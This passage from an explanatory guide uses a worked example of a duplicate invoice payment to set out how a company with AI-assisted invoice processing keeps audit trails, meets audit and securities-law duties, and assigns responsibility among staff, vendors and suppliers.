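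The auditor must test whether the important controls are well designed and work in practice. This includes checking that whoever performs a control has the authority and competence to perform it. Auditors often begin with a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin into the accounts, using the same documents and systems as the staff. For the second copy of CF-2208, a walkthrough would start with the email and end at the ledger, and the record in the table would support each step.

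The PCAOB requires the auditor to test a control directly, because an absence of errors in the accounts doesn't prove that the control works. The seriousness of a weakness depends on the errors it could allow, not on the one that happened to occur. After the double payment, the auditor would therefore consider how much money had been exposed to the weaker duplicate check since January, which could be far more than $48,000.

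In later years, the auditor doesn't have to repeat the previous test of a fully automated control if the control hasn't changed and the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. The exact duplicate check could qualify. The near-duplicate check would need a new test after 14 January, because its result depends on the threshold. An AI agent that its vendor updates every few weeks is unlikely to qualify, and without a record of model versions the company couldn't show that the agent hadn't changed.

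If a vendor's service is part of the company's information system, the auditor also needs evidence about the vendor's controls. The vendor may supply a report from its own auditor, but a report that describes the controls without testing them isn't evidence that they work. The period and software the report covers also matter. The auditor can also test the company's own re-performance of items the vendor processed, so the pump maker's monthly sample of 300 could be useful to its auditor too.

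Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, auditors can't make up for poor-quality evidence by gathering more of the same type. When they use information that the company produced, which would include its audit trail, they must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep it so. A log with a day missing is incomplete, even if it covers the other days in detail. Auditors must also judge whether the information is detailed enough.

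A newer paragraph, .10A, covers electronic information that a company receives from outside and gives to its auditor, such as a supplier's invoice. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and then test either whether the company modified it or the controls over its handling. The requirement applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for a company whose year starts in January, it first applies to the 2026 audit.

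The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) allows the auditor to skip the separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility that a modification has made the information unreliable. The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025), which gives non-binding staff views, applies this to PDF invoices that a company stores exactly as received. In that example, the risk of misstatement is low and each invoice is a small fraction of the year's expenses. In another example, the company's system converts a bank's feed of customer payments into a different format, and the staff conclude that the auditor has to test the data.

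The values an AI extracts from an invoice are more like the converted bank data than the original PDF. If the pump maker keeps the PDF as it arrived, the auditor can check the ledger against it directly. If it keeps only the extracted values, the auditor can check them only against whatever the supplier can provide.

### India's rule on accounting software

In India, the *Companies (Accounts) Amendment Rules, 2021* allow a company to use accounting software only if the software records an audit trail of "each and every transaction", logs every change to the books with its date, and ensures that nobody can disable the trail. The rules set a start date of April 2021, which the government deferred twice. The requirement now applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 April 2023, according to *Audit Trail*, published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India.

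The institute says an audit trail shows who made a change, when, and in which fields, although the rule itself mentions only the date. According to Rajaram, auditors must report whether the trail ran all year for all transactions, whether anyone tampered with it, and whether the company preserved it.

This rule makes it harder to rewrite the books unnoticed, but it might not have helped explain the double payment. The rule's edit log covers changes to the books of account, and the change that mattered was to a threshold in the invoicing software. The log would contain two dated, unedited postings of $48,000. A company can comply with the rule and still be unable to explain why its AI passed an invoice.

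### How much to keep

Emett describes the goal of documentation as "traceability, not paperwork" and wants the amount to be in proportion to what is at stake.

Searching detailed records is usually harder than storing them. If an agent logs 200 steps per invoice, the pump maker's 10,000 invoices a month produce two million entries, and an accountant could spend days looking through them for the reason behind one payment. If the PDF and record for each invoice take up one megabyte, a month's invoices need about 10 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

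The company can make the record searchable by giving each invoice an identifier that links all its entries, including the settings version. The accountant then sees one page per invoice, like the table above, and opens the detailed log only when she needs it. Ordinary software should build that page from the log, because an AI-written summary would itself need checking.

The pump maker can test its record each quarter by having someone who wasn't involved pick five paid invoices and try to reconstruct from the record how each was handled, within 15 minutes per invoice. The test takes an hour and a quarter and costs $60. If the person has to ask a clerk what happened, the record is incomplete.

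The company could delete the agent's detailed steps after the annual audit, unless the law or an open dispute requires them, and keep the invoice records and settings history for as long as it must keep its accounts. The settings history takes up almost no space. If the pump maker had deleted it after 60 days, the 14 January entry would have been gone by the time the supplier's statement arrived.

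Privacy is another reason to limit the log. An invoice from a self-employed electrician may contain his home address and bank account number. If the software copies the full invoice into the log every time the agent reads it, the company has many more copies to protect. If the log refers to the stored file instead, the company can delete the file once it is no longer needed and keep the rest of the record intact.

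The log also contains information about employees, such as how many seconds each approval took. An auditor may need to know that the head of production opened the delivery record before she approved the housings, but her colleagues don't need to see how quickly she works. The company should restrict access to these timings and tell staff what it records. In some countries it may also have to consult employee representatives before it starts recording.

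## Who answers for a wrong payment

The record of the pump maker's $48,000 duplicate payment shows what happened but not who should answer for it. Answering for a payment can mean explaining the error, correcting it, bearing the loss or accepting punishment. A company that looks for one person to do all four will probably choose badly, because the person who can explain an error may have no power to correct it, and an honest mistake can cost money without anyone deserving punishment.

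### The duplicate payment, question by question

People can explain only what they decided or saw. The head of production can explain why she approved the second copy: she had opened the order and the delivery record, and 600 housings had arrived. She can't explain why no duplicate warning appeared, but the accounts payable manager can, because he raised the alert threshold from 85% to 95% in January. As process owner, he also has to explain why no rule compared the delivery notes.

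The correction is urgent because the supplier hasn't yet billed for the second delivery. When that genuine invoice arrives, its delivery record will already be matched to the duplicate, so the invoice will become an exception. If someone sees that the housings arrived and overrides the exception, the pump maker will have paid $144,000 for housings worth $96,000. The controller, who runs the accounting records, should undo the false match, record a $48,000 credit with the supplier and agree to deduct it from the next invoice. The manager restores the old threshold and has someone check the other 140 invoices with similar scores.

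The pump maker has received 1,200 housings and paid for 1,200, so in effect it paid for the second delivery early. If that payment was due on 9 May, it paid 50 days early, which costs about $395 at 6% annual interest. Checking the 140 invoices costs another $560, so the pump maker bears a loss of about $950, much less than $48,000. If it had ordered only 600 housings, it would need a refund, and it could lose most of the $48,000 if the supplier went bankrupt first.

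Punishment depends on what each person knew and could do. The manager raised the threshold in good faith, as company policy allowed, and recorded his reason. Retraining him makes more sense than dismissing him, because dismissal would teach his successor not to record reasons in the settings history. The case would be different if he had raised the threshold to help a friend's duplicate invoices through.

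The table assumes that the finance director, the company's chief financial officer, approved the policy that let him change the threshold alone.

| Person or company | What they explain | What they correct | Share of the loss | Possible punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of production, who approved the invoice | What she checked | Nothing | None | None |
| Accounts payable manager, who raised the threshold | Why he raised it and whether he tested it | The threshold | None | Retraining; discipline if he repeats it |
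| The same manager, as process owner | Why no rule compared delivery notes | The missing rule | None | A lower performance rating if he had ignored earlier warnings |
| Controller | How the payment affected the accounts | The match and the supplier's balance | None | None |
| Finance director | Why one person could weaken the check | The policy on changes | None | Criticism from the board |
| Board | How it oversees the finance director | Any failure to act on the problem | None | Shareholders can replace directors |
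| Software vendor | How the duplicate check works | The weakness, for all its customers | Only what the contract provides | Loss of the contract |
| Supplier | Why its new software sent the invoice again | The credit or refund | Its own staff time | None, unless it knowingly hid the overpayment |

### What the law requires of a US-listed company

If the pump maker's shares traded on a US exchange, federal law would put the first duty on the company. *Section 13—Periodical and Other Reports*, the Federal Reserve's copy of that part of the Securities Exchange Act, requires a listed company to keep books that reflect its transactions accurately and fairly, "in reasonable detail". The company must also have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. "Reasonable" means what would satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs.

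One duplicate among 10,000 invoices doesn't show that the controls fall below that standard. A regulator would have more reason to ask whether prudent officials would let one person, acting alone, weaken the duplicate check. These duties are the same whether a clerk or an AI agent processed the invoice.

An individual commits a crime under these provisions only by knowingly evading the controls, knowingly failing to implement them or knowingly falsifying the books. The manager's honest change wouldn't be a crime under them. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could still bring a civil case over weak controls, because that limit applies only to criminal liability.

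The SEC has shown how it might treat a company that pays the wrong party. *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*, by Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues, describes the agency's 2018 investigation of nine companies that each lost between $1 million and more than $45 million to fraudulent emails. The SEC took no enforcement action. Scheck explains in an article for finance executives that the SEC didn't consider every defrauded company in violation, but expected companies to adjust their controls to the risk of such frauds.

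The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 puts further duties on the chief executive and the chief financial officer. Under section 302, which appears in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, they certify in each annual and quarterly report that:

- they have reviewed the report, and to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue or misleading statement;
- the financial statements fairly present the company's condition;
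- they are responsible for the internal controls and have evaluated them;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in those controls, and about any fraud by employees with a significant role in them, however small.

The duplicate payment probably doesn't make anything in the report untrue. By luck, even the totals are about right, since the company received and recorded 1,200 housings. But the policy that allowed the change could be a significant deficiency, because it could have let many more duplicates through. If so, the finance director must tell the auditors and the audit committee. She couldn't defend herself by saying the vendor had told her the software was accurate. Kenneth Paqvalén, a software company's finance chief, told CFO Upside that if AI produces a wrong number, "it's still my name on the financial statements".

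Section 404 (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7262*) also requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year. The monthly samples and seeded errors could provide some of the evidence for that assessment.

According to govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. For a wilful false certification, the limits are $5 million and 20 years. A finance director who didn't know about a duplicate payment would face neither penalty.

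She could lose a bonus more easily. If misconduct leads to a material breach of the reporting rules and the company has to restate its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay bonuses and profits on share sales from the 12 months after the faulty report. The statute doesn't say the misconduct has to be their own. A $48,000 duplicate is very unlikely to cause a restatement, and an honest mistake isn't misconduct.

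### When the money goes to a stranger

The duplicate payment went to the right supplier. If the pump maker had instead sent $48,000 to a fraudster's account, it would face the legal questions of whether a bank has to compensate it and whether it still owes the supplier.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which states adopt as their own law, governs business transfers. A federal appeals court applied Virginia's version in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (Niemeyer, 2025). In October 2018, Studco, a metal fabricator, received an email with new bank details from someone posing as its steel supplier, Olympic. Studco didn't call to check, although the sender's address ended in "Olysteel.net" instead of "Olysteel.com". It sent four payments totalling $558,868.71 to the new account, which belonged to a woman whom the fraudsters had also deceived.

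The payment orders named Olympic but gave the woman's account number. The credit union's software generated a warning about the mismatch each time, but it produced hundreds or thousands of such warnings a day and nobody read them. The trial court considered this careless and ordered the credit union to repay Studco.

The appeals court reversed that decision. Under section 4A-207, a bank that receives a payment may rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name and number belong to different people. It has no duty to compare them. An unread warning didn't count as knowledge. The official commentary defends placing the loss on whoever dealt with the impostor and supplied the wrong number. Studco paid Olympic a second time and bore the whole loss.

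The judges differed about what the credit union knew. One judge thought a court could infer that an employee had learned of the mismatch before some of the payments, according to *Fourth Circuit*, a summary by the law firm Spotts Fain. An alert about the woman's attempted overseas transfers had prompted an investigation of her account. Even so, a company that sends money to the wrong account number shouldn't count on the receiving bank to notice the mistake, or to cover the loss if it doesn't.

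Courts answer the second question by comparing the buyer with the supplier. In *Yangtze Railroad Fasteners International USA Inc. v. Ohio Valley Trackwork Inc* (Hess, 2026), a buyer wired about $44,000 to a fraudster whose emails appeared to come from the supplier's own address. The lawyer Abshier recounts that the trial court ruled for the buyer because it thought the supplier was better placed to detect the fraud. In April 2026 an Ohio appeals court disagreed. The money went to an account in New Mexico, though the supplier was in Maryland, and the buyer had never heard of the person named on it. The court said the buyer should "at a minimum" have called the supplier.

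The Ohio court left open whether the loss should always fall on the party best placed to prevent it, because neither side had challenged that principle. A California court adopted the principle in *Thomas v. Corbyn* in 2025, according to WGA's *Payer Beware* (2025). The defendants had agreed to pay $475,000 by cheque to settle a lawsuit. Proskauer's *California Court Holds Defendants Liable for Fraudulent Wire Transfer* describes how someone posing as the other side's lawyer asked for a wire transfer instead. The court held the defendants liable for the fraudulent transfer.

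Other courts word the test differently. In Texas, the loss falls on the party "most at fault", according to Andrews Myers' *Wire Fraud in Commercial Payments*. In *Beau Townsend*, a 2018 dispute between two car dealers, a federal appeals court allowed the loss to be split. According to the law firm Troutman, the trial court would have had to decide whether either dealer's carelessness helped the fraudster and divide the loss accordingly, but the dealers settled.

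Suppose a fraudster takes over a supplier's mailbox, the pump maker sends him $48,000 without calling the supplier, and a court considers the pump maker 75% at fault. If the court splits the loss, the pump maker bears $36,000 and the supplier $12,000. If the whole loss falls on the party more at fault, the pump maker bears all $48,000.

English law can also leave the buyer with the loss. Solicitor News' *Buyer loses $825k to scam in jet engine sale claim struck out* (2025) reports that a buyer of aircraft engines paid about $825,000 to a fraudster who had hijacked an email exchange. The High Court struck out the buyer's claim against the seller because the fraudster had no apparent authority to act for the seller.

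These cases depended on how people handled suspicious emails, and no published account of them mentions AI. A buyer whose AI agent accepted the new bank details would probably do no better, because a court could still ask why nobody had called to confirm them.

### What the vendor's contract leaves out

Software contracts commonly leave most of the risk with the customer. The start-up investor Y Combinator publishes a template sales agreement for software companies. Under it, the vendor doesn't promise that the service will be free of errors or give any warranty about the results of using it. The vendor also excludes liability for inaccurate data and indirect losses, and caps its total liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

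If the pump maker had signed such a contract and paid $30,000 a year for its invoicing software, it could recover at most $30,000 for everything that went wrong. It might recover nothing for the duplicate, because the vendor could cite the exclusion for errors or the threshold the customer had changed. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, and the template isn't specific to accounts payable, so a finance team has to read its own contract.

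A dispute over $950 wouldn't be worth a lawyer's fee. The pump maker would gain more from terms that require the vendor to supply its logs, explain how a score works, give notice of updates and correct faults by a set date, even if the vendor didn't pay for errors.

### Whether the EU's AI Act applies

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, if it is itself such a product, or if it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or assessing eligibility for public benefits. Reading, coding and matching suppliers' invoices isn't listed, so Article 14 doesn't require a company in the EU to have a person oversee AI used for ordinary invoice processing.

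Related uses can be high-risk under Annex III, which includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. An AI tool that scored each clerk's reviewing could therefore fall under the Act even though the invoicing software doesn't. Annex III also includes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, but not AI that detects financial fraud.

The Act is still a useful model. Under Article 14, overseers should understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and be able to override or stop the system. Article 26 requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The pump maker can apply the same standards to its own approvals, even though it has no legal duty to do so.

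### Whose fault it was

Some people would hold the last approver responsible. If a manager can sign for a payment and later blame the software, her signature means little, and she has less reason to check the payment first. A vendor's product strategist similarly told PYMNTS that accountability ultimately stays at the transaction level. The principle is easy to apply because the log shows who approved the payment and when.

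In the duplicate case, though, the last approver was the second releaser, not the head of production. If his task was to check the receiving bank accounts, he did it correctly, since the money went to the supplier's real account. The head of production correctly confirmed that 600 housings had arrived. Blaming either of them would mean blaming someone for a check that the company had assigned to software.

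The principle works better if the signature covers a specific question. If the head of production had confirmed the delivery without opening the record, and the housings hadn't arrived, she would be at fault, provided she'd had time to check the record.

The opposite view is that responsibility belongs to those who design and manage the process, because an approver may lack the time, information or power to refuse a payment. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this concern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with limited control over an automated system may take the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

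One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light led operators to believe an open valve had closed, but much of the blame fell on them. The head of production was in a similar position when the duplicate check gave no alert. Elish's cases show how blame can be misplaced, though a few accidents can't show how often this happens in offices.

On this view, the threshold matters more than the approval. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, an alert would have had a 60% chance of stopping the payment, and the manager's change removed that chance. But he was responding to a real problem with false alerts. The finance director had let him make the change alone, and the board had presumably trusted her to set the policy. The same reasoning can keep extending responsibility upwards, even to people who don't handle invoices.

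The idea of a moral crumple zone can also become an excuse. An approver with ten invoices a day, a clear display and the right to refuse has real control over what gets paid. If she approves all ten in half a minute without opening any of them, a wrong payment is largely her fault.

A third group wants vendors to share the loss. A vendor can correct a fault once for every customer, and it sees errors across many companies, whereas the pump maker sees only its own. If faults cost the vendor nothing, it has less reason to look for them. In the pump maker's case, the vendor could add the missing check on delivery notes more easily than each customer could.

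The vendor can reasonably reply that the customer chose the setting that silenced the alert. Making the vendor fully liable for payment errors would also raise the price of the software. If one invoice in 10,000 led to an unrecovered loss of $10,000, the vendor would have to charge about $1 more per invoice, or $10,000 a month at the pump maker's volume. Careful customers would be charged for losses caused by careless ones unless the vendor could tell them apart.

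A fairer contract would make the vendor pay for failures it controls, such as an unannounced update that makes the software fail a test it used to pass. The customer would pay for errors caused by its own settings. Responsibility for the missing delivery note check is harder to assign, because the vendor could have built the check and the process owner could have asked for it.

Some causes lie outside both companies. The supplier's new billing software, which the pump maker had no way to test, sent the invoice again. This could become more common as companies' AI agents deal directly with one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, argue that as agents work across organisational boundaries, more of the necessary controls move beyond the reach of the company using the agents. For each risk, they ask who is in a position to act. For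 the duplicate invoice, the supplier could stop its software from reissuing old invoices, and the pump maker could catch any that still arrived.

### When a person can fairly answer for a decision

All three views are more persuasive when the person or company they blame could have prevented the error. An individual can fairly answer for a decision only if she has authority, information, time and competence. If she lacks the authority to refuse a payment, checking it carefully won't change the result. She also can't know that she should refuse unless she has information about the earlier payment, time to read it and the competence to understand it.

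Emett's guidance supports part of this rule. It says that the owner of an AI system must have the authority to make changes and be accountable for their outcomes, and warns that "assigning ownership without capability invites failure". It also recommends a matrix that assigns responsibility for areas such as prompts and data rules, and says companies should set out the consequences of negligent oversight in advance.

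The head of production had everything she needed to confirm the delivery but no information about the duplicate, so she answers only for the delivery. The manager had the authority to raise the threshold and the competence to test it. He could have listed the past alerts between 85% and 95% and counted how many were real duplicates. If he had time to do this and didn't, he answers for the change. The finance director answers for a policy based on the assumption that raising any threshold was safe.

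Someone could abuse the rule by choosing to stay uninformed, such as a manager who never opens the monthly report. People should therefore have to say when they lack one of the four. The person they tell then becomes responsible for supplying it or moving the decision to someone else. If a clerk reports that she has 150 invoices and only three minutes for each, her manager can't later blame her for working too fast.

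The rule concerns fault, so it doesn't answer the other three questions. The controller has to correct errors that he didn't cause. The company bears most losses even when no employee was at fault, and in many places the law limits what an employer may deduct from wages. The law can also impose duties even when not all four conditions are met. The finance director certifies the accounts whether or not anyone gives her good information, so she has a strong personal reason to demand it.

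### A responsibility table for the pump maker

In this table, each decision has a named role, and each role has the four things it needs.

| Decision | Who answers | Authority | Information | Time | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company want and receive the goods? | Budget holder | Can hold, dispute or part-pay | Invoice, order and delivery record | Half an hour a day for ten invoices | Knows the purchase |
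| Is the invoice a duplicate, and are the match and account right? | Accounts payable accountant | Can block the invoice | Earlier invoices and all delivery notes | Five minutes per invoice | Can code invoices without AI |
| Is a proposed rule or threshold sound? | Accounts payable manager | Can tighten alone; proposes any loosening | Test results on past invoices | Two days a month | Knows which way each setting works |
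| Should the company loosen a check? | Finance director | Can refuse | List of invoices that would change | Half an hour per change | Understands the accounting effect |
| Does the batch agree with the approved invoices? | First releaser | Can stop the batch | Approved invoices and possible duplicates | Half an hour per batch | Knows normal payment patterns |
| Are the bank accounts right? | Second releaser | Can stop the batch | Changed accounts and call records | Half an hour per batch | Has training in payment fraud |
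| Are the records correct after an error? | Controller | Can correct entries and hold a supplier's payments | Audit trail and supplier's statement | Time set aside at month end | Qualified accountant |
| Which steps may AI complete alone? | Finance director | Can pause the AI or add staff | Monthly test results | One hour a month | Can interpret error and catch rates |
| Is the finance director managing the risk? | Board's audit committee | Can order an independent review | Test results and serious incidents | An item at each quarterly meeting | At least one member understands AI controls |

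The accountant's row applies only to invoices that reach her. The finance director answers for the decision to let the other 7,000 a month skip review. Putting a clerk's name beside one of those invoices in the log would create a moral crumple zone, with the clerk recorded as responsible for a payment they never reviewed.

The vendor and the supplier aren't in the table because the pump maker can't assign them duties on its own. It can name an employee to pursue each of them. For example, the manager could pursue the vendor about software faults, and the controller could pursue the supplier for refunds.

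A deputy needs the same four things as the person she replaces. If the finance director is away and her deputy can't interpret the test results, a proposal to loosen a check should wait. If the budget holder has 40 invoices one day instead of ten, the half hour in the table isn't enough. The company then has to give her more time or send some invoices to someone else who knows the purchases.
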